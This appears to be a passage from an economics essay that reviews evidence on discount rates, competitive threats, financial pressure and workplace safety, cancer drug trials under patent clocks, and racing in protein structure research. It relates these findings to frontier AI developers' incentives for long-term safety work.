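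The hazard rates implied by AI leaders' forecasts are far higher. At a cost of capital of 8.4%, a hazard rate of 25% gives a discount rate of 44.5%. Only one in twenty of the discount rates that Gormsen and Huber recorded was above 27.5%, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 15%, and some of those were high only because of how head-office costs were treated. A developer that included its chief executive's forecast in its discount rate would have a rate far above the normal range for large companies.

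Firms are also slow to change their discount rates. Gormsen and Huber compared pairs of observations of the same firm at different dates.

| Years between observations | Change in discount rate for each point of change in the cost of capital | Share of discount rates that had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | About 0 | 17% |
| 3 to 4 | About 0.25 points | 33% |
| 12 or more | About 0.6 points | About 75% |

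The estimate for the longest interval is too imprecise to rule out full adjustment. About 70% of firms had revised their estimate of their cost of capital within two years, so managers knew the cost had changed and chose to delay adjusting their discount rate.

### Whether a new threat would change the rate quickly

These results count against the idea that a firm quickly raises its discount rate when it sees a new threat. If most firms leave the rate unchanged for years while their financing costs move, they may well leave it unchanged when a new technology appears. But firms seem to react faster to threats to their business than to changes in financing costs. Discount rates rose sharply around the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. The finance chief of Lincoln National, an insurance group, said in 2009 that the company had been "hiking up those discount rates quite considerably".

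Gormsen and Huber found that when share-option prices implied more uncertainty about firms' futures, firms with hard-to-resell assets raised their discount rates more than others did. This fits the standard theory of the value of waiting. An eight-year research programme is just as hard to undo, because a firm cannot resell half-finished research.

A threat can also affect a decision without changing the discount rate, because the chance that a project's return never arrives properly belongs in the forecast of that return. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), a summary of their research, Gormsen and Huber explain that a firm with a slow-moving discount rate still responds fully to news about its future cash flows. Managers who expect a product to be obsolete in three years can remove the later years from the forecast and cancel the project the same week, while the official rate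 stays at 12%. Stable discount rates are therefore only weak evidence that firms ignore such threats.

Firms with more market power use higher discount rates, though having few serious rivals might be expected to make them more patient. An earlier draft, *Corporate Discount Rates* (2023), put the difference at 1.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of market power, which is a typical difference between firms. Since 2002, firms with little market power have lowered their rates as capital became cheaper, while those with more have kept theirs roughly stable.

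Gormsen and Huber favour the explanation that managers like a high, steady discount rate because it shows investors that they are careful with money. Of the firms that explained their policy on a call, 59% argued along these lines. But a high rate leads a firm to turn down good projects, which lowers its profit, and a firm under competitive pressure can't do that for long. Ordinary competition therefore seems to push discount rates down, which favours projects that pay off slowly. So more competition is not the same as a shorter horizon, though this is little evidence about how a firm behaves when it expects its whole market to disappear.

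The evidence linking discount rates to investment is stronger. A discount rate one percentage point higher is associated with an investment rate 0.8 percentage points lower over the following year, even after controlling for analysts' forecasts of the firm's cash flows. This is still a correlation, and it covers investment in general, with no separate figure for safety spending.

Investors also discount the future, and managers may follow them. In *Are U.S. firms becoming more short‐term oriented?*, Sampson and Shi (2023) used share prices to infer how much investors discounted each firm's future cash flows between 1980 and 2013. They started with a standard model of the cost of capital and estimated how much further investors discounted the firm (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Is Corporate Short-Termism on the Rise in the U.S.?*, 2017). This extra discount rose over the period, both on average and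 within individual firms. According to Georgetown’s McDonough School of Business, it averaged 2% in recent years and was as high as 30% for some firms. At a discount rate of 10%, an extra 30 points equals a hazard rate of about 21% a year, the same as Amodei's even chance within three years.

Investors might discount a firm that heavily because they expect new technology to displace it, but they might equally expect an ordinary bankruptcy. Economists also disagree about whether markets have become too impatient. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Kaplan noted that critics have said this for at least 35 years, and he found little long-term evidence of the damage they predicted in corporate profits, valuations or venture capital returns.

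### What firms do when foreign rivals arrive

A cut in import tariffs works as an experiment because it exposes some industries to new competitors but not others. Frésard and Valta (2013), in *Competitive Pressure and Corporate Investment*, studied 91 large cuts in American tariffs between 1974 and 2005, which affected 1,108 firms. The average tariff fell by half and the foreign share of the market grew by 19%. They matched each affected firm with a firm of similar size, cash flow, debt and growth prospects in an unaffected industry, and compared their changes in investment.

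The exposed firms reduced capital spending by 17% from its earlier level and built up cash. The two groups had followed similar paths before the tariff cuts, and larger cuts had larger effects, so it is reasonable to think the new competition was the cause. The published version, *How Does Corporate Investment Respond to Increased Entry Threat?* (Frésard and Valta, 2016), reports a 7.2% fall in investment. A 2014 working paper expresses that figure as a share of the firm's capital, so it isn't directly comparable with the 17%.

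The versions differ on research and development (R&D), the more interesting result for safety research. The 2013 draft reported that exposed firms also cut R&D, by 1.47% of their total assets. In the later working paper, Valta and Frésard (2014) found that firms reduced only tangible investment, such as plant and machinery, and not intangible investment, which includes research. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that entry threats reduce physical investment, but not that they reduce research.

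The reductions in investment came from firms with small market shares, mostly the less productive ones. Industry leaders and firms in concentrated markets did not change their investment. The reductions were much larger where the tariff cut led to a large rise in imports than where few foreign rivals came. Either firms reacted more to the arrival of rivals than to the prospect of it, or they correctly foresaw which tariff cuts would matter. The difference is important because the claim about discontinuities is about what firms do before anything has happened.

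### Why some threatened firms invest more

A threatened firm may invest to keep a rival out. If it builds extra capacity, signs up distributors or wins customers' loyalty first, a newcomer can expect to earn less and may stay away. Frésard and Valta cite research on 24 chemical industries in which one firm's investment temporarily made its rivals less likely to expand. They also cite a study of retailers facing Walmart's arrival, in which large and profitable chains increased their investment and financially weak ones reduced it.

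Investing less can also be a strategy. Rivals know that a firm with a large established business has a lot to lose in a price war, so investing less can make its threat to fight one more believable. Frésard and Valta found that the cuts in investment were concentrated in markets where theory predicts this behaviour and where keeping rivals out would have been expensive.

Alternatively, the firm can try to avoid competing directly with the rival. Fieler and Harrison (2018), in *Escaping Import Competition and Downstream Tariffs*, found that firms invest in differentiating their products from imports, and that this is associated with higher productivity and a shift to more skilled work. IESE Insight, a business school publication, describes a comparison of American makers of electronics and electrical appliances over five years, before and after Chinese firms entered the market. Firms whose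 products closely resembled the Chinese imports innovated more than other firms, and those facing a directly equivalent Chinese product increased their innovation the most.

These findings on capital spending and innovation may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can close a factory and file more patents in the same year. Firms also differ widely from the average. *Investment Responses to Trade Liberalization* covers a change in American trade policy that reduced uncertainty about future import tariffs. Investment fell in the more exposed industries relative to others, and the fall was concentrated in plants with low productivity and few skilled workers. In plants with many skilled workers, investment rose with exposure.

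*Foreign Rivals Are Coming to Town* (Bao and Chen, 2018) comes closest of these studies to measuring an expectation. Bao and Chen searched more than 35,000 media outlets for news that multinational companies might invest in a country, and used it to measure how threatened each domestic firm was. Threatened firms raised their productivity, innovated more and changed their mix of products. The response had a U-shaped relationship with initial productivity, so weaker firms did not simply respond less. The result shows that news of a threat can lead a firm to invest more.

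None of this implies that a threatened firm spends more on safety. A firm rushing to release a different product wants its best engineers working on it. Its research budget could grow while fewer people check and maintain the existing product. Finding out whether safety suffers requires looking at accidents.

### Whether safety is what firms cut

Companies do not generally keep a separate account of what they spend on safety, so researchers count injuries instead. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, examined whether workers get hurt more often when their employer is short of money. They matched American government records of injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned them.

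A one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's ratio of debt to assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to current or future debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. These comparisons are within the same workplace over time, so permanent differences between workplaces, such as steelworks and offices, can't explain the result.

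A badly managed firm might have both more debt and more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Firms that gained cash tended to have fewer injuries and firms that lost it tended to have more, especially if they were already in debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. Any one of these comparisons could be misleading, but each event affected different firms, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

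Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that safety spending is easy to cut because benefits such as fewer lawsuits and less downtime come gradually, and serious accidents are so rare that a manager can seldom prove the money prevented one. A firm short of cash may therefore cut this spending even when it would have paid off. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and which federal investigators blamed partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

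Cohn and Wardlaw found that firms with an injury rate one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that owners pay for much of the harm themselves, through higher wages or lost output, rather than simply passing it on to others, and that firms still cut safety when money is short.

Pressure from lenders has a similar effect. When a firm breaks a condition of its loan, such as a limit on debt, its creditors gain influence over how it is run. The 2023 study *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* found that workplace safety gets worse after such a breach, and attributed this to the cost-cutting that creditors demand.

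An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, however, found that firms with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study used a small sample and did not track the same workplaces over time, and that a firm can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

### Earnings targets and product recalls

Pressure to meet an earnings target is closer to a short horizon than a shortage of cash is, because a manager who is about to miss a target has a reason to value savings this quarter above preventing accidents next year. A study by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, summarised by the public health blog The Pump Handle, found that workers were hurt more often at firms that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that beat them comfortably or missed them.

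Firms that narrowly met their forecasts had more injuries than firms that missed them, so profitability alone doesn't explain the pattern. The most likely explanation is that some managers reached the target by cutting maintenance or training, or by pushing workers harder, while firms far from their targets had nothing to gain from this. But these managers were responding to a stock market deadline, and they still expected the company to exist the following year.

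Worker injuries are also only one kind of harm, and the risks that worry AI developers fall mainly on customers and the public. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2014 working paper by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, which found that firms with more debt were more likely to recall a product. They also cite two studies in which airlines with lower profit margins had more serious accidents. These results suggest that financial pressure on a firm also puts its customers at risk. Recalls are an awkward measure of safety, though, since a firm with good inspectors may recall faulty products that another firm would leave on the market.

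### What happens when business is good

If lack of money makes firms less safe, a boom should make them safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tests this in American metal mines, where world prices change for reasons outside any single mine's control. It combines three decades of quarterly prices for 16 metal commodities with each mine's injuries, working hours and safety inspections.

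Their model explains why the answer isn't obvious. Accidents, A, depend on output, q, on safety training, T, and on safety equipment, E. Training takes workers away from production, so T falls as q rises. If the price of the metal, p, goes up, accidents change by

dA/dp = (∂A/∂q × dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T × dT/dq × dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E × dE/dp)

The first term is positive because the mine produces more, and working faster is more dangerous. The second is also positive because workers spend less time in training. The third is negative because a richer mine can borrow more cheaply and buy better equipment. Theory alone doesn't determine the sign of the total.

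A 1% rise in the metal's price led to 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker, so a 20% rise would mean roughly 3% more. Inspectors also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price, including more that they attributed to the employer's negligence or wilful disregard. Tired or inexperienced workers are therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect. Managers seem to have moved effort from safety to production.

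Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of extra cash from the effect of a higher price for a mine's own metal. Many mines belong to companies that also own mines producing other metals. When the price of one mine's metal rose, the parent company had more cash to share with its other mines, where an hour of work was worth no more than before. Injuries at those other mines fell, so extra cash by itself improved safety, as Cohn and Wardlaw would predict. But when the cash came from a higher price for the mine's own output, the incentive to produce more outweighed this effect.

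The opportunity cost of safety is the value of what a firm gives up to provide it. The mines faced this cost, as firms do in race models. A temporary chance to earn more was enough to reduce safety at the mines, even though they weren't racing one another for a single prize and their owners had no reason to expect that mining would soon end.

### How far AI developers resemble these firms

Cohn and Wardlaw's main explanation for cuts in safety, that firms are short of money, applies only weakly to frontier developers, which have had abundant capital. A mine in a boom is a better comparison, because demand for AI models is strong and each month of a researcher's time or a data centre's capacity could go into a product that customers are waiting for. The sister-mine result also suggests that more money would improve a developer's safety only if it did not come with a stronger reason to hurry.

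A firm with plenty of capital can still be short of other resources. The 2023 draft by Gormsen and Huber mentions an argument that firms short of managers' attention ration it by demanding higher returns. A frontier developer may be similarly short of experienced researchers and computing power. It could then turn down a slow safety project that it could easily afford, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that it expects a disruption soon.

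The research on threatened firms suggests, if anything, that frontier developers would invest more. They lead a concentrated industry and employ highly skilled people, and firms like that in the tariff studies maintained or increased their investment. But those firms faced a much smaller threat. Three years after the tariff cuts, the average exposed firm's profit margin was about 13% lower, a loss that still left it able to operate. A frontier developer also expects to help cause the discontinuity and hopes to gain from it, which gives it a motive to invest that a manufacturer facing cheaper imports lacks.

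The harms also differ. Injured workers can demand higher wages, claim compensation or leave, and a firm can count injuries every month. Much of the harm from a failure of advanced AI would be an externality, and developers have no long record of such failures from which to learn that they have cut safety spending too far. If firms neglect safety even when the harm is frequent, measurable and partly theirs to pay for, they may neglect it more when the harm is rare, hard to measure and borne mostly by others. But this extrapolates from one kind of harm to another, and developers also face public attention that few mines do.

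The timing of the injuries limits the comparison most. In the mines, injuries rose soon after the price did, and in Cohn and Wardlaw's data they rose within a year of the debt. The firms must therefore have cut something that prevented injuries in the short term, which could have been repairs, training, supervision or a slower pace of work. The equivalent for an AI developer is testing and monitoring current models, which a short horizon should not reduce and might even encourage. Researchers can't tell from injury records whether firms also gave up work that would have prevented accidents ten years later. To find out, they need an industry where they can observe how long each project takes to produce a return, as they can with clinical trials of new drugs.

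## Cancer drug trials that take too long to pay

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug in the United States must usually show that patients who take it live longer, which takes more time when the patients are less ill. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials whose results came out in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for one, which enrolled men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 13 months and took three years in all. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the other, which enrolled men whose cancer had not spread, followed them for a median of nine years and took 18 years in all.

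Budish and colleagues asked whether companies generally leave slow trials to others, and whether they thereby neglect research that would be worth doing.

### A patent clock that starts before the trial

An American patent lasts 20 years from the day the company files for it. Drug companies file when they discover a compound, because a rival might otherwise patent it first. The trials come afterwards and use up years of the patent before the company can sell the drug. Once the patent expires, other manufacturers can copy the drug and most of the profit disappears. A three-year trial therefore leaves 17 years of protected sales, while a 20-year trial leaves none.

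Delay makes a drug less valuable to the public as well as the company, so a preference for quick trials is a sign of neglect only if the value falls faster for the company. For example, suppose a drug yields 1 unit of value at the start of each year once its trial ends, and never becomes obsolete.

| Who values the drug | Three-year trial | Ten-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| The public, at a discount rate of 10% | 8.26 | 4.24 |
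| A company at 10%, with a patent that expires in year 20 | 6.63 (80% of the public value) | 2.61 (61%) |
| A company at 15%, with a patent that never expires | 5.04 (61%) | 1.90 (45%) |

Discounting alone makes the slow drug worth about half as much as the fast one, even to the public. Because the patent expires, the company also loses a fifth of the fast drug's value and nearly two fifths of the slow drug's. If the trial takes c years, the patent lasts T years and everyone discounts returns by a factor of δ per year, the company counts a fraction 1 − δᵀ⁻ᶜ of the public value. That fraction shrinks as the trial gets longer.

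A company that is too impatient also undervalues the slow drug, as the last row shows. If its patent never expires and the company multiplies next year's returns by ηδ, with η below 1, the fraction it counts is proportional to ηᶜ, which also shrinks as c grows. Budish and colleagues call this impatience corporate short-termism. Their tests can distinguish the combined effect of short-termism and the patent clock from ordinary discounting, but they cannot separate those two causes.

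There is some direct evidence that companies consider how much patent life a drug will have left. Budish, Roin and Williams interviewed venture capitalists for *Do fixed patent terms distort innovation?* (2013), an earlier version of the study. "It happens all the time that we pass on a drug," one said, explaining that too little of its patent would remain. Confidentiality agreements prevented the investors from naming any of the drugs.

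### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

Research that companies never start is hard to count because it leaves few records. Cancer is an exception, because doctors classify patients by the organ where the cancer began and how far it has spread. Researchers can look up how long each group usually survives and use that to estimate how long a trial would take, even if nobody has run one.

Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with American survival records, which gave them 201 groups of patients with an average of 945 trials open to each. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom lived for five years. Only about 6,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom lived that long. More than 17,000 trials were for cancers that had come back after treatment,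 and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The relation was similar after adjusting for the number of patients with each cancer or the years of life lost to it. It also held across different stages of the same cancer and when the most advanced cancers were excluded, so heavy research on dying patients does not fully explain it.

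In an online appendix to a later paper, Budish, Roin and Williams calculated from this that each extra year before a drug reaches the market reduces research by roughly 7% to 23%. That range assumes the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth. Other plausible assumptions widen it to between 6% and 54%.

### What public funders do differently

Public agencies also prefer quick results, but they don't depend on selling a drug before its patent expires. For every ten-point increase in the survival rate, the number of private trials fell by about 13% and the number of public trials by 8.6%. If companies avoided long trials only because everyone values early results, the two declines should be the same. Budish and colleagues describe the private relation as 35% larger, but they divide the 4.4-point gap by the private figure. Measured against the public figure, the private decline is about 50% larger.

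Public and private trials differ most among the longest trials. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and essentially all of them were public. The longest private trial took 18.7 years, apart from six whose recorded dates are probably typing errors. We would expect a cut-off just short of 20 years if patent expiry deters firms from running longer trials, but there are too few such trials to rule out impatience.

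The comparison has two weaknesses. The registry lists no sponsor for about half of the trials, which would matter if the missing data were related to survival time. Public agencies may also choose long trials because companies avoid them. In that case, companies still neglect slow research, but the gap between them and public agencies exaggerates how much.

### When regulators accept an early measure

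A trial can finish sooner if regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that stands in for survival. Doctors treating leukaemia can count blood cells to see whether a drug is working, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long accepted such counts. It approved 92% of drugs for blood cancers based on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% for other cancers.

Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. More importantly, the number of blood cancer trials did not fall as survival rose. Blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials for patients who survive only briefly, for whom measuring a drug's effect early saves little time.

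This is the main reply to the objection that early-stage cancers attract fewer trials because they are scientifically harder to treat. If blood cancers were easier to study in general, they should have had more trials at every survival rate. The reply is good but incomplete, since the science could be unusually promising only for the blood cancers that patients survive longest.

Cancer prevention shows the same pattern. By 2011 the FDA had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer, and each approval relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, only had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

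To estimate the losses from the delays, Budish and colleagues compared how much survival improved for blood cancers and other cancers between 1973 and 2003. They calculated that if other cancers had followed the pattern of blood cancers, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, or about one extra year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that comes to around 890,000 life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, the total is worth $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

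The 2013 version attributed this whole loss to the patent term. The published paper rightly dropped that claim, because patients would benefit from getting drugs sooner even if companies were perfectly patient and patents never expired. The estimate also assumes that doctors could find equally good early measures for every other cancer.

### Other objections

Longer trials also cost more, and a surrogate endpoint reduces both the cost and the wait, so the evidence from blood cancers can't show which of the two deters companies. Comparing companies with public funders helps separate the two effects, because a higher cost should deter a public agency too.

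Companies can also recover some of the lost time under a 1984 law, which adds half a year of patent life for each year in trials, up to five years and subject to an overall cap. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Patent System Crimps Drug Innovation for Toughest Diseases* (2019) covered an analysis by Erika Lietzan and Kristina Acri, who found that long development shortens the protected period even with these extensions. Filing more patents seems to help little. *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, by Durvasula and Ouellette, found that patents per drug rose sharply over four decades while the average time without generic competition barely changed.

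*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reports findings that appear to contradict the main result. Companies mainly sponsor trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of the four often survive for many years. But these are also among the most common cancers, so companies could favour them for their market size and still avoid slow trials among cancers with equally large markets.

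### A later test with drugs already on sale

A stronger test follows the same drug as its protection runs out. Impatience alone should affect a company about as much ten years before protection ends as two years before, whereas the shrinking time left to earn money should matter more as the end approaches. Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Markets for Innovation*, tracked 990 drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014 and counted their later approvals for additional diseases. Proving a new use takes expensive trials, and once cheap copies are on sale, doctors can prescribe those for the new use and the company earns nothing from its discovery.

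In the tenth year before their protection ended, 7% of the drugs gained a new use. The share then declined steadily and was close to zero after expiry. About 95% of the 511 new uses came before protection ended. The diabetes drug metformin illustrates the kind of new use that may be going undeveloped. Generic versions arrived in 2002, and later signs suggested that it might treat or prevent cancer. One oncologist who was ready to begin work said that companies withdrew once they realised the results would come after the patent expired.

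Two other explanations, that researchers run out of ideas as a drug ages or that companies rush every promising use to market before its protection expires, do not fit the rest of the data well. Approvals of pills that combine the old drug with another, a combination companies can still protect, more than doubled in the year of expiry. Publicly funded papers on a typical drug continued at about ten a year, while other publications declined. Drugs that happened to have longer protection gained about 3.8% more new uses for each extra year. This result assumes that drugs needing long trials are otherwise just as likely to have new uses, which is hard to verify.

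The effect is smaller than the 2015 estimate of 7% to 23%, which Budish, Durvasula and colleagues acknowledge may be too high because it also captures short-termism. *Patents and Research Investments* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2016) found surprisingly little evidence on how research responds to patent length, and newer estimates disagree widely. The 2025 results imply that doubling a drug's protection would raise the number of new uses by 35% to 49%. Bertolotti (2022) estimates that a 1% longer patent raises innovation by around 3%, an effect at least six times as strong.

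Bertolotti also found that research fell after news that patents would last longer, but before the new term took effect. This is unusually direct evidence that expecting a change can alter research spending. Companies were probably waiting for the better terms, so the finding doesn't show how they would react to an expected loss.

### What carries over to safety research

Drug companies easily pass the first of the three tests because they know when their patents expire. They also do less long-term research than the science alone would explain. Cancer trials are therefore good evidence that a closing window shifts research towards quick projects. However, the projects are commercial, like the slow reliability programme in the earlier example, and the evidence is more about the mix of research than its total.

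A frontier developer might fund more long-term safety work if it had an equivalent of the blood count, such as a result on today's models that regulators and customers accepted as evidence about later ones. Finding a measure that deserves such trust takes a long time. Levels of a protein called PSA rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but the protein doesn't drive the disease, so lowering it may not help the patient. Budish and colleagues point out that researchers identified blood pressure and cholesterol as warning signs of heart disease through a federal study lasting decades. No single company had much reason to pay for it, since its rivals would have gained as well. AI safety researchers also can't check an early measure against disasters that haven't happened.

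The public loses when a company abandons a drug that would arrive after its patent expires, because the drug would still help patients. Safety research completed after a discontinuity helps only if its findings still apply, so a developer that correctly forecasts a discontinuity could be making the right choice for everyone by dropping a slow programme.

The comparison is weakest on the forecast, because a company can plan around a tangible patent expiry date, but a discontinuity has no published date. Suppose the drug in the table faced a 5% chance each year of losing its market for good, an average wait of 20 years. With a three-year trial, the drug would be worth 4.72 instead of 6.63, because even quick work might come too late. With a 25-year trial, it would be worth 0.19 instead of nothing, because the market might last. When the date is uncertain, slow work is therefore worth much less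 than quick work but still has some value, and managers who disagree about the date can reach opposite decisions about the same programme.

Trial counts also show only which projects companies choose, not whether they rush the ones they keep. Researchers competing to publish the same discovery provide better evidence on rushing.

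## Competition and quality in protein structure research

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to understand diseases and design drugs. Two teams often work on the same protein without knowing about each other, and the first to publish gets more of the credit. Journals require teams to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which leaves an unusually good record of how careful they were. Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive in *Race to the Bottom* to measure how the fear of being beaten to publication affects the quality of the work.

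To solve a structure, a team usually grows the protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals give sharper data, and more time spent adjusting the model gives a closer fit. Hill and Stein combined three scores into one index of quality: the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data the team had set aside, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. These scores don't measure how important the protein is, and the archive calculates or checks them itself, so authors can't inflate them.

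### Why a rival shortens the work

Hill and Stein's model describes a scientist who chooses how long to work on a project, m. The project has a potential P, the credit that a perfect result would earn, and the scientist achieves a share of it, Q(m), which rises with m but ever more slowly. The winner of the race gets full credit and the loser a fraction b. If π is the chance of winning and r the discount rate, the scientist chooses m to maximise

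e⁻ʳᵐ × P × Q(m) × S, where S = π + (1 − π)b

Waiting raises Q but lowers S, the expected share of the credit, because a rival may finish first. The best time to stop is when

Q′/Q = r − S′/S

The left side is the percentage gain in quality from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the discount rate plus the rate at which waiting reduces the expected credit. Fear of a rival therefore has the same effect as raising the discount rate, and so does expecting a discontinuity.

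This condition no longer contains P, so a project's importance is not in itself a reason to hurry. But important projects attract more rivals, which makes S fall faster. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their least careful work on the most important proteins.

### Lower quality on the most important proteins

To test this prediction, Hill and Stein needed a measure of a project's potential that didn't depend on how the project turned out. They used facts that a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers already mention it. They used a statistical procedure to select, from more than 4,000 such characteristics, those that best predicted how often other scientists would cite the project's paper in its first three years. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank but are good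 enough to separate promising proteins from obscure ones.

The main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. In ordinary university and company laboratories, about 10% of high-potential projects ended in a close race, compared with 6% of low-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

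Among projects led by the same scientist, the high-potential ones still scored about half a standard deviation lower on quality, so any preference careless scientists have for famous proteins explains little of the difference. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in that comparison. Speed is also the weaker measure, because the archive's dates start when the team takes its crystals to the X-ray machine and leave out the months spent growing them.

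Important proteins might also be harder to solve. Structures of larger proteins score worse on quality, but adjusting for size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Since size captures only part of the difficulty, Hill and Stein also looked for scientists who solved important proteins but had little reason to race.

### Teams with less reason to race

Structural genomics groups are publicly funded consortia that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories, so they had less to lose if someone else published first.

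Structural genomics groups finished more than a year sooner on average than ordinary laboratories, largely because they seldom wrote a paper. It is therefore more useful to compare how each group's work changed as a protein's potential rose. Ordinary laboratories spent less time on proteins with more potential, while structural genomics groups spent slightly more. Quality was about the same in both for the proteins with the least potential, but ordinary laboratories fell further behind as potential rose. Hill and Stein attribute this pattern to competition, and estimate that it made ordinary laboratories finish high-potential structures over four months faster and at 0.4 standard deviations lower quality.

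Quality also fell with potential in the structural genomics groups, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If those groups cared somewhat about being first, the estimate of 0.4 is too low. It could instead be too high, because the groups chose smaller and less-studied proteins, and hidden difficulty may rise faster with importance among the proteins that ordinary laboratories chose.

In the simplest test, structures that ended in a race took about five months less than others but were of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that races identified afterwards are a poor guide to the rivals scientists feared at the time, so they also compared human proteins, which have more medical uses, with those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race, and the estimates imply that this lowered their quality by 0.2 standard deviations. If competition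 were the only cause, going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either the recorded races capture only a small part of the competition, or human proteins score lower for other reasons as well.

A survey experiment by Hill and Stein provides better evidence of cause, because they randomly assigned what each scientist read. Among 309 structural biologists, those who imagined a project worthy of a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for a more modest project. Those who imagined that a rival was very likely expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who thought it very unlikely. Fear of a rival also reduced an index of planned checks by 3.4%, and reduced plans to repeat the main experiment or run further ones by 5% to 10%. These reductions are proportionally smaller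 than the reduction in time, so much of the saved time may come from working harder or putting other projects aside. A larger survey, with 8,237 replies from ten fields of science, produced similar results. However, only about one in ten of the scientists contacted for each survey replied, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

The archive data end in 2018, before Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold transformed the prediction of protein structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that scientists were still solving structures experimentally at almost the same rate as before.

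### The cost of doing the work twice

Rushing isn't always wasteful. A biologist who only wants a rough idea of how a protein works may be better off with an imperfect structure now than with a perfect one next year. Whether rushing wastes work depends on whether later scientists can build on the first result. Hill and Stein give the example of a survey of egg proteins from 700 bird species. If it had been published a year early with half the species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating anything.

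Improving a protein structure usually means starting again with new crystals. Suppose a team can produce a blurry structure in six months or a sharp one in a year. If it chooses the blurry one and another team later spends a year producing the sharp one, the two teams will have spent 18 months on a result that one team could have produced in 12. Sharpness matters most for drug design, and by a common rule of thumb, about 35% of the first structures from ordinary laboratories were too blurry for that use.

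Later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Assuming a cost of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Different assumptions about the cost of a structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

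The high figures count every repeated structure, including many that were no better than the original. Counting only those that improved on the original gives about $2.5 billion, which is a more plausible cost of rushing. Even that may be too high, since some improvements probably came from better equipment, and the estimate doesn't subtract what other scientists gained by having the first structure a few months sooner. On the other hand, it leaves out any delay to drug development. Other teams and their funders pay for most of the repeated work, so part of the damage is an externality.

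### What coming second really costs

Teams need to hurry only if finishing first is rewarded more than finishing second. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), measured the difference. The archive keeps each structure secret until publication but records when the team deposited it, so Hill and Stein could identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public.

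The losing papers received 21% fewer citations over five years and were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 3% less likely to be published at all. In a typical pair, the winner got 56% of the citations and the loser 44%. Winning teams were slightly more likely to come from leading universities, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results.

These races were close, so they understate how much finishing second often reduces a paper's citations. Papers released within a month of each other received about equal attention, while those eight months behind received about half as many citations as the winner. Part of that gap may exist because weaker teams took longer to publish. Losing also affected scientists' other work, which received 20% fewer citations in the five years after a race, and 34% fewer for newcomers.

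Even so, the competition is far from winner-take-all, and it is less harsh than the scientists believe. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project, then compared their answers with data from the archive.

| | Scientists' estimate | Archive, full sample | Archive, cases most like the survey's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
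| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

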